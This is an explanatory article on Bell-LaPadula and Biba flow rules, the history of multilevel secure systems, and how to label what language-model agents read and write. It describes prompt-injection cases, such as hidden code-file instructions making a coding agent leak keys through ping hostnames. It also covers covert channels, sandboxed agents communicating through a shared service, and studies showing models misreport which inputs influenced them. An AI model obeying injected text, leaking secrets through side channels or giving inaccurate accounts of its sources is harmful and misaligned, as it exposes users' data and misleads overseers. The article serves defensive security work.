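# Bell-LaPadula, Biba and multilevel security for language-model agents

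## What do the Bell-LaPadula and Biba models say?

The Bell-LaPadula and Biba models are rules about where information may move within a computer system. Bell-LaPadula protects secrecy by keeping classified information from people without the clearance to see it, while Biba protects integrity by keeping unreliable information out of the files and programs that people depend on. D. Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula published their model from 1973 onwards at the MITRE Corporation, a research contractor to the US Air Force. Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, published his in 1977. Both sets of rules are now candidates for governing language-model agents, which are programs that read documents and act on them with little supervision.

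The Air Force originally worried about time-sharing mainframes, which many people used at once. In the textbook chapter *Multilevel Security*, Ross Anderson recounts that commercial operating systems of the early 1970s protected their users poorly, and that engineers who fixed one flaw soon found another. The Pentagon's World Wide Military Command and Control System turned out to be vulnerable to Trojan horses, programs that do hidden work beside their advertised job. After that, only people with a Top Secret clearance could use it. This arrangement is called system-high operation. The whole system runs at the highest level of anything on it, and every user holds a clearance for that level. System-high operation is simple but shuts out everyone with a lower clearance. The Air Force instead wanted a multilevel secure system, a single machine that holds information at several levels, serves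 users with different clearances, and keeps each user from information they are not allowed to see.

### Levels, compartments and labels

A level is a rank of sensitivity. The American levels run from Unclassified up through Confidential and Secret to Top Secret. Anderson writes that officials originally marked a document Secret if its compromise could lead to deaths and Top Secret if it could lead to many deaths. A clearance is the matching permission for a person, and it depends on how thoroughly the government has vetted them. In the United States, a Secret clearance involves checking FBI fingerprint files, and a Top Secret clearance also involves reviewing the previous five to fifteen years of the person's life.

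Levels alone are too coarse, since few people with a Top Secret clearance need every Top Secret file. Governments therefore add compartments, which are named restrictions, often codewords for a single operation or intelligence source. A reader needs every codeword on the file as well as the right level. A label combines the level and the set of compartments, for example (Secret, {CRYPTO}).

One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and it includes all the other's compartments. In symbols, (l₁, C₁) ≥ (l₂, C₂) exactly when l₁ ≥ l₂ and C₁ ⊇ C₂. For example, (Top Secret, {CRYPTO}) dominates (Secret, {CRYPTO}). But (Top Secret, {DAFFODIL}) and (Secret, {CRYPTO}) are incomparable, because the first lacks the CRYPTO compartment and the second has a lower level.

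Suppose now that an analyst writes one report from two sources, one at (Secret, {CRYPTO}) and one at (Top Secret, {DAFFODIL}). The report's label has to dominate both, and should be no higher than that requires. It takes the higher of the two levels and the union of the compartments:

(Secret, {CRYPTO}) ⊕ (Top Secret, {DAFFODIL}) = (Top Secret, {CRYPTO, DAFFODIL})

The operation ⊕ is the join. Its result here is stricter than either input, so a colleague cleared for (Top Secret, {DAFFODIL}) can read the second source but is not allowed to open the report.

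Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, generalized this arithmetic. She assumed a finite set of labels, a partial order that defines which label may flow to which, a lowest label for public information, and a join that gives the least upper bound of any two labels. A set of labels with these properties is a lattice. She justified the assumptions on grounds of consistency. If a program may copy *a* into *b* and then *b* into *c*, it would be pointless to forbid copying *a* directly into *c*. If *a* and *b* may each flow into *c*, then something computed from both may flow there too.

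The number of possible labels grows quickly with the number of compartments, because n compartments have 2ⁿ subsets. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) cites a lattice from common military practice that has four levels and eight compartments. That allows 4 × 2⁸ = 1,024 labels, of which the military used 21.

### No read up, no write down

Both models describe a system as subjects acting on objects. A subject is a program running on behalf of a human user, and an object is a file, a message or any other container of information. Sandhu warns that people often confuse users with subjects. For example, an officer with a Top Secret clearance can log in at Secret, and the programs she then starts are Secret subjects with no access to her Top Secret files.

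Writing λ(s) for the label of a subject and λ(o) for the label of an object, the first rule is the simple security property:

A subject s may read an object o only if λ(s) ≥ λ(o).

This is "no read up", which applies the rule for paper documents to programs. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, stated it as a condition on both clearance and need-to-know, and their first volume contained no other flow rule. In its last pages, they point out that a subject with permission to append to a file could add material more sensitive than the file's classification. A reader cleared for the file but not for the added material could then open it without breaking the rule.

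Sandhu's example of a Trojan horse shows how bad that gap is. Tom and Dick hold Secret clearances and are honest. Harry has no clearance. Tom keeps a Secret file called PRIVATE and lets Dick read it. Dick uses a text editor that Harry wrote. Whenever the editor opens a file, it copies the contents, without Dick's knowledge, into a new file that Harry may read. The first rule alone does not stop this, because nobody reads up. The editor runs as Dick's Secret subject, so it may read PRIVATE, and the copy it writes is Unclassified, so Harry may read the copy.

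The second rule closes the gap. It has the odd name of *-property, pronounced "star property":

A subject s may write to an object o only if λ(s) ≤ λ(o).

Under this rule, called "no write down", Dick's Secret editor can write its hidden copy only at Secret or above, where Harry cannot read it. If Dick runs the editor as an Unclassified subject, it cannot read PRIVATE. The rule does not keep the copy from Harry if he also holds a Secret clearance, because the two properties restrict only flow between different labels. To control flow within a label, the model has a third condition, the discretionary security property, which requires every access to also appear in a table of permissions that users can edit.

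The *-property restricts programs rather than people. A user cleared to Secret may write an Unclassified letter because she is trusted to put nothing secret into it, but she has to log in at Unclassified to do so. Software is not trusted in this way, so if a program could carry information from what it reads to what it writes, the model treats it as having done so.

Taken literally, the rule lets an Unclassified program overwrite a Secret file that it cannot read, so some systems let subjects write only at their own label. In Bell and LaPadula's consolidated 1976 report, "write" access meant both reading and writing, so it also required equal labels. A separate "append" mode let subjects write to objects with higher labels without reading them.

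Denning combined the two rules into one condition. A process p may read from a₁, …, aₘ and write to b₁, …, bₙ only if p's label dominates the join of the labels of everything it reads, and the label of each thing it writes dominates p's label. This condition is crude because it ignores what the program does with the data, but it catches flows that are hard to find by following data from one variable to the next. For example, if b starts out nonzero, the statement "if a = 0 then b := 0" lets anyone who later looks at b learn whether a was zero, even when the assignment never ran. Denning called this an implicit flow. A label on the whole process catches it because nothing can pass from a to b unless p's label lies between theirs.

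### When labels may change

In the simplest version every label stays fixed, which is awkward because users often don't know at the start of a session how sensitive the material they read will be. Under the high-water mark rule, a program starts with a low label that rises to cover everything it has read. In Anderson's example, a process that has read files at Secret and Crypto marks every file it then creates at least Secret Crypto. If it next opens a file at Top Secret Daffodil, all its later output is labeled Top Secret Crypto Daffodil, and it can no longer write to the temporary files it was using. Most application software needs changes to handle this.

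Tranquility is the principle that labels stay fixed. Bell (1988), in *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security*, distinguished a strong form from a weak one. Under strong tranquility, no object's level changes after the system starts. Under weak tranquility, a level changes only when a subject with the authority to change it explicitly asks. Multics, the time-sharing system that Bell and LaPadula used as their worked example, came close to the strong form. According to *Multics Design Document MDD-002*, a label could change only by special privilege or by returning the object to the system, which for a file meant deleting it.

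Raising a file from Unclassified to Secret can leak information, even though the change looks harmless. Sandhu shows that it leaks no secrets if an Unclassified subject makes the change, but it can if a Secret subject does. The file disappears from the view of every Unclassified program, so a Trojan horse running at Secret can send a message down to those programs by choosing which files to raise.

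### What the rules leave to the builders

An intelligence analyst who edits a Top Secret document into a version fit for Secret readers needs a program that can write down, meaning that it reads at one level and writes at a lower one. Such an authorised release of information at a lower level is called downgrading. A lattice cannot allow downgrading as a special case, because if Top Secret may flow to a sanitising program and that program may flow to Secret, then by Denning's transitivity Top Secret may flow to Secret directly. System builders handle it as an exception by using a trusted subject, a program allowed to break the flow rules because its owners believe that it does so only properly. Bell (1974) added trusted subjects to the model in the third volume of *Secure Computer Systems*, on the condition that somebody first demonstrates that the subject will not cause the kind of leak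 the *-property exists to prevent. Anderson observes that most real applications need some kind of trusted subject, and that Bell-LaPadula includes no guidance on how to build one.

The rules also need a mechanism to enforce them. A study by James Anderson for the US government, which preceded the Bell-LaPadula model, proposed a reference monitor, a small, tamper-proof mechanism that checks every access and is simple enough for people to analyse fully. The Orange Book, the US Defense Department's 1983 criteria for evaluating secure computers, adopted both this idea and the model's rules. Keeping the mechanism small proved difficult. Ross Anderson reports that the trusted part of a real system often consists of the entire operating system core and many of its utilities.

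The rules govern only channels meant for communication. A covert channel is a path that leaks information even though it wasn't designed to carry any. For example, a Trojan horse running at Secret can take up most of the machine's memory or leave it free, and an Unclassified program can tell which by requesting some. By repeating this, the Trojan horse can leak a file bit by bit. Sandhu puts the possible rate as high as several million bits per second where nobody has tried to reduce it. Both he and Denning treat covert channels as outside the scope of lattice models and as a problem for engineers who study the particular machine.

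### The System Z dispute

The 1976 Bell-LaPadula report included a proof of a basic security theorem. In outline, the theorem holds that a system is secure if it starts in a secure state and no step adds, or leaves in place, an access that breaks one of the three properties. Supporters cited the theorem as a reason to trust systems built on the model.

John McLean attacked that inference in 1985 in *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula*. He reversed the *-property, so that programs could write down freely and, in his example, copy secrets into the Washington Post. Then he proved the same theorem for the reversed model by the same steps. He concluded that the theorem is a fact about induction. If a system starts with a property and every step preserves it, the system keeps that property, whatever it is. The theorem offers no evidence that the property makes the system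 secure.

McLean's second attack, in *Reasoning About Security Models* (1987), targeted the definition itself. He described a system with a single operation, which he named System Z. Whenever a subject requests any access to an object, the system lowers every subject and object to the lowest level, enters the permission in the table, and grants the request. Each resulting state satisfies all three properties, since nobody can read up or write down when everything is at one level. System Z is therefore secure by the model's definition, even though it gives every subject any access it requests. McLean concluded that no definition of security can succeed if it covers only individual states and not the transitions between them.

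Bell replied that McLean had mistaken a tool for a definition. In engineering, a model is an abstraction that covers only selected features of a problem, as Newton's laws describe the motion of planets but not nuclear forces. Bell-LaPadula was meant to cover only three features of security. A designer who wants to rule out System Z can add tranquility. Bell also argued that mass downgrading is not always wrong. Forward observers, soldiers who carry equipment close to the enemy, may need a function that overwrites every file and then regrades the empty files to Unclassified before the equipment is captured.

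Bell and McLean disagreed about whether the model already included tranquility, the principle that labels stay fixed, and each was right about a different document. The first theorem of 1973 holds all labels fixed, as Bell said. McLean was discussing the 1976 report, which does not mention the principle and includes a rule for Multics that violates it. The flaw was already visible in the 1973 volume, where a revised theorem allows the system to lower an object's classification at any time "without security compromise". The mass regrading that Bell wrote out in 1988 meets that theorem's conditions.

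McLean has the stronger argument on the substance. Bell's forward observers are safe because the equipment overwrites the files before they are regraded. But the model does not represent this overwriting, as Bell himself noted, so judging the regrading safe requires knowledge from outside the model. The practical lesson of System Z is that the two flow rules protect a system only as well as some further rule controls changes to the labels.

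McLean added, crediting Debbie Cooper, that the *-property is stricter than it needs to be for a program with no memory, because such a program has nothing left to leak once it has closed a Secret file. A program with memory could still leak what it read, so lowering a subject's label after it has read something secret is safe only if the subject forgets it.

### Biba's rules for integrity

Biba turned the same machinery to a different harm. An enemy who alters the target coordinates of a missile does damage without learning any secret. For Biba's purposes each subject and object carries an integrity label, written ω, which ranks how far people may rely on it. Information may flow from more trustworthy places to less trustworthy ones and never back. His best-known policy, strict integrity, mirrors Bell-LaPadula:

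A subject s may read an object o only if ω(s) ≤ ω(o).

A subject s may write to an object o only if ω(s) ≥ ω(o).

The first rule, "no read down", means that a program that maintains the payroll may not take input from an anonymous upload. The second, "no write up", means that the program that handles the upload may not change the payroll. Windows Vista applied the second rule by running its web browser at a low integrity level by default, so an attacker who took over the browser should not have been able to change system files.

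The "no read down" rule is severe, since much useful work involves reading things one does not fully trust. Biba also set out looser policies. Under one of them, the low-water mark policy, a subject may read anything, but its integrity level falls to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read, and it may then write only at or below its new level. The order of work therefore matters. A maintenance program may update the system settings and then read a file from the internet, but if it reads the file first, it can no longer update the settings.

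Under the ring policy, a subject may read anything without lowering its integrity level, and the only restriction is on writing up. An untrustworthy program therefore can't alter a trusted file directly, but a trusted program can still read bad data and copy it into that file. The file's integrity then depends on how well the trusted program checks its input.

| Policy | A subject may read | A subject may write to | The subject's own label |
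|---|---|---|---|
| Bell-LaPadula, fixed labels | objects its label dominates | objects whose label dominates its own | stays fixed |
| Bell-LaPadula, high-water mark | objects its user's clearance dominates | objects whose label dominates its current one | rises to cover what it reads |
| Biba, strict integrity | objects of equal or higher integrity | objects of equal or lower integrity | stays fixed |
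| Biba, low-water mark | anything | objects at or below its current integrity | falls to the lowest thing it reads |
| Biba, ring | anything | objects of equal or lower integrity | stays fixed |

### Both models at once

A military system needs both secrecy and integrity, but using one label for both, on the assumption that Top Secret material is also the most reliable, would stop information from moving between levels. With a single label, Bell-LaPadula lets a subject s read an object o only if λ(s) ≥ λ(o), and Biba allows it only if λ(s) ≤ λ(o). Both conditions hold only when the labels are equal, and the same is true for writing. A Secret program could therefore read and write only Secret files.

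A single label wrongly assumes that secrecy and integrity rise together. An intercepted enemy message may be Top Secret but full of lies, and an operating system's code may be public even though everything on the machine depends on it. Builders therefore give each subject and object two independent labels, a confidentiality label λ for Bell-LaPadula and an integrity label ω for Biba. A subject s may read an object o only if λ(s) ≥ λ(o) and ω(s) ≤ ω(o), and may write to it only if λ(s) ≤ λ(o) and ω(s) ≥ ω(o). Sandhu reports that several operating systems, databases and network products for the military used this scheme.

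He also shows that combining the two models adds nothing new mathematically. If the integrity ordering is inverted, so that low integrity is at the top, information flows upwards in both lattices, and they can be combined into one larger lattice. Its top level holds very secret, unreliable information, and its bottom level holds public, highly reliable information. A mechanism that can enforce Bell-LaPadula can therefore enforce both models once the labels are changed. Steven Lipner designed such a scheme for commercial data processing. It allowed 192 labels and used nine, but he still had to let the system-control programs write down.

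### Language-model agents

An agent is a language model that an ordinary program runs in a loop. The model takes in text and produces more text. It retains nothing between calls, so each time the program supplies all the text the model will work from: standing instructions, the user's request, documents and the results of earlier steps. This text is called the context window. The program also gives the model tools, such as searching a file store, opening a web page, running code or sending a message. When the model's output contains a request to use a tool, the program carries it out, adds the result to the context window and calls the model again, until the task is finished or a limit stops it. During one task, a Secret report, a Top Secret message and a page from the open web can all end up in the same context window, where any word in them may affect what the agent writes next.

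## What counts as reading and writing when the program is a language-model agent?

Bell-LaPadula and Biba restrict which objects a subject can read and write. Applying them to an agent first requires deciding what counts as a subject, an object, a read and a write.

| Term in the models | In an agent | Cases that are easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The running agent with its context window | Helper agents that it starts |
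| Object | Documents, messages, stored memories, logs | Lists of file names, caches |
| Read | Anything that enters the context | Tool descriptions, error messages, search snippets |
| Write | Anything that leaves the context | Web addresses, search queries, log entries |

The subject has to include the agent's context as well as the language model, because one copy of a model may serve hundreds of agents at once, and only the text in each context separates an agent that handles Top Secret files from one that answers questions about public holidays. The third volume of Bell and LaPadula's reports describes subjects as surrogates for users. An agent fits that description because it acts for a person who cannot see everything it does.

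Reading covers more than opening files. The same 1974 volume points out that a file's name may be Secret, so the directory that lists it needs a label too. An agent that searches a file store gets back titles and snippets, so it may read something classified before it opens any document. The model's weights also count as read at every step, so training on classified text would raise the label of every context.

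A tool call can be a read and a write at once. When an agent fetches a web page, it sends out an address that whoever runs the site can see. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper, reports a flaw of this kind in the coding agent Claude Code, which needed human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places, but not for ping, a utility that checks whether another computer is reachable. Instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent put secret keys into the name of the computer it was checking, and looking up that name delivered the keys to the attacker. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a post about securing agents, suggests that a tool that only fetches information but reaches the outside world should be allowed only when everything the agent sends is public.

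Security researchers treat the agent's reply to its own user in different ways. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels the data an agent handles. Costa and colleagues treat replies as inconsequential and check labels only before tool calls, though they note that a system can check replies too. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) gives every reply channel its own label, so that a public chat ranks below an organisation's internal one. A multilevel system needs the second approach, because a user cleared for Top Secret may have logged in at Secret. Costa and colleagues also assume that no adversary sees the traffic between the agent program and the model. If the model runs on a remote server, each call writes the whole context there, so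 the server's label must dominate the context's.

When an agent stores a memory, it writes data that may be read later in another context. Bhattarai and Vu imagine a research group's assistant that learns one scientist's preferred settings for crystallography experiments and saves them in shared notes. When a colleague asks what the group is working on, the assistant answers from the notes and reveals an unpublished line of research. To prevent this, a memory has to keep the label of the context that produced it, and that label has to be combined with the label of any context that later loads the memory. Logs are easier, because Bell-LaPadula's append mode lets a Secret agent add entries to a Top Secret log that it cannot read.

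A read also lasts longer for an agent than it did in the original model. The 1974 volume lets a subject lower its current level after a check against the objects it has open, so a program that has closed its Secret files can pass. When an agent closes a document, the text stays in its context, and the read lasts until that text is gone. But the language model retains nothing between calls, so the surrounding program can end the read by starting a new context that contains only lower-level text. This meets McLean's condition for lowering a subject's label, provided no summary, memory or working file is carried over from the old context.

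### Why the context counts as one mixture

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each new token, a mechanism called attention can draw on every earlier token. Bhattarai and Vu stress that the model processes an operator's instruction and a sentence from a stranger's web page in the same way, and that the text carries no unforgeable mark of its origin. Writing "SECRET" beside a paragraph only adds another token. A monitor outside the model can record the inputs and outputs but cannot tell which input shaped which output.

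Asking the model which inputs it used does not solve the problem. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven frontier models questions that came with a user's suggested answer, and told them to end each response with a line listing what they had relied on. They then asked the same questions without the suggestion. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when the suggestion was included, but at most once in four tries without it. Nine of the eleven models listed an influential suggestion in only 1–31% of cases. GPT-5 mini listed 71% of influential suggestions, but also 65% of those that had made no difference.

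A model's visible reasoning is a somewhat better guide, but still unreliable. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on multiple-choice questions with planted hints. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it in their reasoning 39.7% to 89.9% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned four smaller open models on examples labeled by the removal test, which raised their balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on influential and non-influential cases) to between 0.85 and 0.90, where guessing scores 0.50. But one of the trained models still erred on about one response in six. The removal test is also too lenient for secrecy, because it treats a document as having no influence if the document only confirmed what the model would have said anyway, though a more confident answer could reveal something. An attacker who can steer the agent's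 email through a prompt injection can also try to steer its account of its sources.

The safe default is therefore to give the context the combined label of everything in it. For a context that holds items x₁, …, xₙ, the context label is

λ(context) = λ(x₁) ⊕ λ(x₂) ⊕ … ⊕ λ(xₙ)

and everything the agent writes carries that label. Integrity runs the other way, so the context is only as trustworthy as its least trustworthy item. These are the high-water and low-water marks, applied to text instead of files. Recent designs for agents have converged on them. *SPA* (2026) raises confidentiality and lowers integrity whenever a value depends on several sources. In *APPA* (2026), each new item can only preserve or tighten the restrictions on what the agent does next. FIDES's basic version gives each model response the joined label of all the messages and tool descriptions the model received.

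The standard behind this is noninterference. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which defines a formal language for describing agents, states it as a guarantee that only inputs labeled n or lower can influence a result labeled n. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the definition must use probabilities. Roughly, changing the Secret inputs must not change the probability of anything an Unclassified observer might see. The combined label meets this standard for the text of an output, however the model works, because every input's label is at or below the output's label.

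Costa and colleagues cite a more permissive method by Siddiqui and others, which looks for the messages that influenced a response and then generates the response again from those messages alone. The second response can carry a lower label because the model generates it without seeing the other messages, so there is no need to trust the model's account of its sources. Some information may still leak through the choice of which messages to keep, since the analysis that selects them uses all the messages.

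### A harmless email that the rule blocks

Suppose an analyst with a Top Secret clearance asks an agent to send an Unclassified email about this week's weather. During the same task the agent has already read a public weather report, a Secret table of supplies and a Top Secret intercept. Its context label is

Unclassified ⊕ Secret ⊕ Top Secret = Top Secret

The simple security property allowed all three reads because the agent was running for a user with a Top Secret clearance. But the email would be a write down from Top Secret to Unclassified, so the *-property blocks it.

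Even if the draft contains only a copy of the forecast, the block is correct under the model, which assumes that an untrusted program may pass on anything it has read. The 1974 volume argues that if a program did so, the system could no longer rely on its own labels.

An agent can transfer information without copying any text. Suppose the intercept mentions a landing at a certain port on Thursday. The agent might then include Thursday's forecast for that port in the email because the port now seems relevant. A search for classified phrases would find none, since every word would come from the public report, but the choice of port and day would have come from the intercept.

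The analyst can still get her email. A second agent, started at Unclassified with only the weather report, may send it. Under the high-water mark rule, the first agent could also have sent the email if the agent had written it before opening the supply table. Otherwise, someone with the authority to downgrade the draft has to release it.

The same method of combining labels works in an office without classification levels. In an example from Microsoft, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails, including one from Priya that previews the quarterly sales figures and one from Marco, who may not see those figures yet. Each label is the set of people allowed to read something, and combining two labels keeps only the people in both: {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}. The agent therefore may not send Marco a reply on its own, whatever the reply says. If Priya had copied Marco on her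 email, the result would be {Alex, Marco}, and the agent could send the reply.

An agent that retrieves many documents will rarely keep a low label. If a fraction p of the documents is Top Secret and the agent draws n of them independently, the chance that its context stays below Top Secret is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 2%, this chance falls below half at 35 documents and is about 13% at 100.

The 13% figure is pessimistic because it assumes that the documents in a context are classified independently. Searches return documents on one subject, and classified documents cluster by subject, so some contexts will hold many Top Secret documents and others none. In the extreme case, where all the documents in a context share one level, 98% of contexts would stay below Top Secret. A real system would fall between 13% and 98%, although both bounds would be lower for an agent assigned to a sensitive subject,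 because its p is higher.

Compartments make this worse. If each of eight compartments appears on 2% of documents, again independently, an agent that reads 100 documents picks up about seven of the eight on average. Few colleagues would be cleared for all the compartments needed to open its report, even if most of the report came from material they could read. This is label creep, the tendency of labels to rise until most output is marked higher than its content warrants.

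### Outputs that don't look like messages

The context label protects secrets only if the monitor checks every path out of the context. The agent's choice of tool is one such path. If an agent reads an intercept and then checks the train timetable for one particular city, whoever runs the timetable service learns which city. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES controls the data an agent sends, but not what an observer can infer from the order of its tool calls. They write that closing this gap would essentially mean forbidding any tool call that may write to a public place after one that may read something secret, which they consider too restrictive. The *-property requires this same restriction under the high-water mark, so Bell-LaPadula is stricter here than FIDES, a leading system for labeling agents' data.

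Refusals carry information. Chinaei (2026), in *Causality Laundering*, shows that when a monitor denies an agent access to a file, the agent may learn that the file exists and is protected, and can mention this in a later message. Software that tracks only returned data misses the leak, because the denied request returned none. Chinaei's monitor treats the first tool call after a denial as possibly influenced by that denial. On the mapping used here, the denial is a read and needs a label. If a file's existence is Secret, an Unclassified agent should get the same response as it would for a file that doesn't exist. When the agent refuses a user's question, the refusal is a write with the context's label.

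An observer may also learn something from how long an agent takes or how much data it sends. These are covert channels of the kind that Sandhu and Denning left to engineers, and Costa and colleagues leave timing and network packet length out of their analysis.

Shared services can connect agents that their operators meant to keep apart. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recounts an incident during internal training and testing at OpenAI, in which agents in separate sandboxes communicated through a service that supplied software packages. Agents in several sandboxes could change the service's data, so one agent could read what another had written. A cache, which keeps recent results to speed up a system, can also leak information. If agents at different levels share one, a low-level agent can infer from a faster response that someone else recently asked for the same thing.

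An agent may also start helpers and send them instructions. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a design for an agent operating system, ensures that a helper never has more rights than the agent that started it. This limits what the helper can do but does not make the instruction itself safe to send. If a Top Secret agent asks an Unclassified helper for Thursday's weather at a certain port, the request is already a write down.

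### How much text should share a label

The simplest choice is one label for a whole session. Zou and colleagues judge this sound but unusable, because a single untrusted web excerpt would taint every memory the agent formed that day. They instead label each stored memory according to the passages that support it. Software has to identify those passages, and an attacker can write text that blurs the boundaries so that the label is too low. Zou and colleagues accept this risk and rely on limits on the agent's tools as a second defense. This approach is unsuitable for classified material, because such limits restrict what programs do on a computer but not what a permitted message reveals.

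Labels on whole documents match how people already mark files, but a Top Secret report may contain many Unclassified paragraphs. If each paragraph has its own label, a program can pass only the Unclassified ones to the agent and keep the agent's context label low. FIDES can also label individual fields in a tool's output, such as an email's sender and body.

Finer labels, such as those on individual paragraphs, help only before the model reads the text. Once Secret and Unclassified paragraphs are in the same context, they count as one mixture, however carefully someone marked them. Labeling single tokens would add little because, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* observes, token boundaries do not determine which text belongs together. The paper suggests using existing divisions, such as message boundaries or the website each passage came from.

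For outputs, *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) shows that one decision per tool call is too coarse. In a harmless call to a messaging tool, for example, the user names the recipient and the text of the message draws on an outside document. In an attack, the document also determines the recipient. A monitor that judges the call as a whole must either block the harmless call or allow the attack. A monitor that labels the recipient and the text separately can distinguish the two. But separate labels help only if the two parts have separate origins, for example because a program copied the recipient from the user's request before the model read the document. If the model wrote both after reading everything, both carry the context label. Much of the work in building systems that enforce labels around agents therefore goes into keeping text out of the context.

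### Whose clearance the agent carries

An agent that works for a Top Secret analyst could run with her full clearance or a lower one. The 1974 volume gives each subject a maximum level and a current level, which may not exceed the maximum. For an agent, the maximum is the highest label of data it may read, and the current level is its context label.

An agent that runs at the user's full clearance can find anything she could find, including the one Top Secret report that contradicts all the others. But her employer trusts her to keep Top Secret material out of an Unclassified letter, and nobody has grounds to trust the agent to do the same. A broad search can also raise the agent's context label on a task that needed nothing classified, and a prompt injection can use the agent to reach every file she can open.

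A lower maximum avoids much of this. If the analyst starts the weather agent with an Unclassified maximum, the simple security property stops it from opening the intercept, so the *-property does not need to block the email. However, the agent may give an incomplete answer without being able to identify what it missed.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to integrity. When a model reads untrusted data, its privileges fall to those of the data's source, whatever the user's rights are. In one example, a program that fetches a page from an outside website gets an error when it tries to write the page's contents to the user.

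The best default is the lowest maximum level that lets the agent do the task, and the user or the system should set it before the agent reads anything. An agent that chose the level for its next task after reading Top Secret text could signal through that choice, just as a Secret program can signal by choosing which files to raise.

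## Why were so few multilevel secure systems built?

Parts of the US Air Force wanted a multilevel secure system before anyone knew how to build one. Its Military Airlift Command ran a mostly unclassified cargo and passenger service, but occasionally flew classified missions with the same aircraft and crews. By 1970, according to Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015), the command wanted to handle both kinds of mission on mainframes that people without a clearance could also use. The Air Force Data Services Center in the Pentagon wanted programmers with Secret clearances to write models that analysts would apply to Top Secret data. Lipner took part in much of this history. He managed Bell and LaPadula at MITRE and later cancelled a high-security product at the computer maker Digital.

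### Two reports and a cancelled project

Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation led a task force that met from 1967 to 1969 and issued a classified report in 1970. It concluded that the technology of the day could not provide a secure open system, one that protects classified information from uncleared users of the same machine. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) quotes Air Force major Roger Schell's complaint that the Ware panel had listed the problems and offered almost no solutions.

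In 1972 Schell commissioned a second study, led by James Anderson. Anderson's panel reported that every team that had tried to get around the security controls of existing systems had succeeded. It estimated that the Air Force was losing $100 million a year because it lacked multilevel systems, and it proposed $8 million of research, about one month's losses. The plan centred on the reference monitor, the small mechanism that checks every access. Schell wanted to build it as a security kernel, a primitive operating system that holds all the security functions, so that flaws in the rest of the software could not cause a leak.

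Lipner finds the Anderson report surprisingly silent about the commercial computer industry. The panel assumed that the government would finish the research and ask for bids, and that capable suppliers would then build the systems it wanted.

MITRE's demonstration kernel for a minicomputer had about 1,000 instructions. In 1974, the most privileged part of Multics contained about 44,000 lines of code, with another 10,000 in trusted processes, according to Van Vleck's *B2 Security Evaluation*. Schell's Project Guardian aimed to rebuild Multics around a kernel. Prototypes suggested that this could halve the privileged part but would make the system noticeably slower. Some senior Air Force executives believed that industry would solve any problem worth solving, and headquarters never fully funded the project. It collapsed in 1976, early in the design phase.

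The Data Services Center meanwhile bought a version of Multics that enforced both flow rules without a kernel. It eventually ran six Multics machines, two of which held information at several levels. Everyone who used the classified machines had a clearance, so Multics met only the easier of the Air Force's two needs.

### The Orange Book and its results

In the late 1970s Stephen Walker, an official in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, changed the government's strategy from paying contractors to build secure systems to grading the products that computer companies sold to everyone. A new centre at the National Security Agency (NSA), with Schell as its deputy director, published the Orange Book in August 1983. The table below lists its classes, based on the summary in the National Research Council's *The Orange Book* (1991). The last column lists systems named as likely candidates in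 a 1982 draft or in a speech Schell gave that year.

| Class | Main requirement | Expected candidates |
|---|---|---|
| D | None; the product failed to reach a higher class | – |
| C1 | Users can protect their files from one another | Unix |
| C2 | Logins and audit records make each user accountable | RACF, an IBM security add-on |
| B1 | Labels and mandatory flow rules | A modified Honeywell GCOS |
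| B2 | A formal policy model, labels on everything, attention to covert channels | Multics |
| B3 | A full reference monitor, small enough to analyse | Multics as Project Guardian would have rebuilt it |
| A1 | The functions of B3, with a formally verified design | SCOMP, a Honeywell communications processor |

Staff at the centre called B1 "training wheels". They expected companies to pass at C2, add labels to reach B1, and then do the real work of building systems at B2 and above. Lipner reports that by 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and SCOMP, had passed at B2 or above. Three products had passed at B1, and companies had completed 12 evaluations at C2. Buyers had even less choice than these figures suggest, because the owners of Multics cancelled it in June 1986, the month its final evaluation report came out.

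The later record is little better. Lipner's yearly figures for 1984 to 1998 total 76 evaluations, 15 of them at B2 or above. Several of the 15 were repeat evaluations of SCOMP or of Secure Xenix, a version of Unix for personal computers.

### Technical obstacles

Proof took a lot of skilled labor. Class A1 required builders to prove that a system's design matched its security model. No class required proof that the code matched the design, though early drafts of the criteria had included a class A2 for that. On one early project, a program of just over 4,000 lines, a trained specialist verified perhaps two to six lines of code per working day. At that rate, verifying SCOMP's kernel of about 10,000 lines would have taken 7 to 20 person-years, and the kernel that Digital later wrote, with almost 50,000 statements, would have taken 33 to 100. MacKenzie and Pottinger cite an estimate that fewer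 than 200 people were trained to do this work.

Experts disagreed about whether it was worthwhile to verify a system's design without also verifying its code. Robert Boyer and J Moore, who had built a leading theorem prover, called this a "travesty of mathematical proof", since a verified design is no reason to trust a system until someone shows that the running program implements it. Peter Neumann, who worked on a provably secure operating system at the research institute SRI, thought code proofs were irrelevant if the specification was wrong. He added that by the time evaluators finished with a system, the vendor would be three or four versions ahead.

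The proofs did not cover covert channels because the Bell-LaPadula model does not describe them. Designers can reduce leaks through shared resources by giving each level a fixed share of the disk and processor, but then capacity sits idle at one level while users wait at another.

The Defense Department's target for such leaks was about one bit per second. Ross Anderson writes in *Multilevel Security* that developers of ordinary time-sharing systems never consistently did better. At that rate, a one-megabyte satellite photograph would take about three months to leak, which may be tolerable, but a 128-bit cryptographic key would take about two minutes. This is one reason the military does its encryption in separate hardware.

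Secure parts can also combine into an insecure whole. Anderson describes a device with two secret inputs, H₁ and H₂, and a stream of random bits, R. Its public output is

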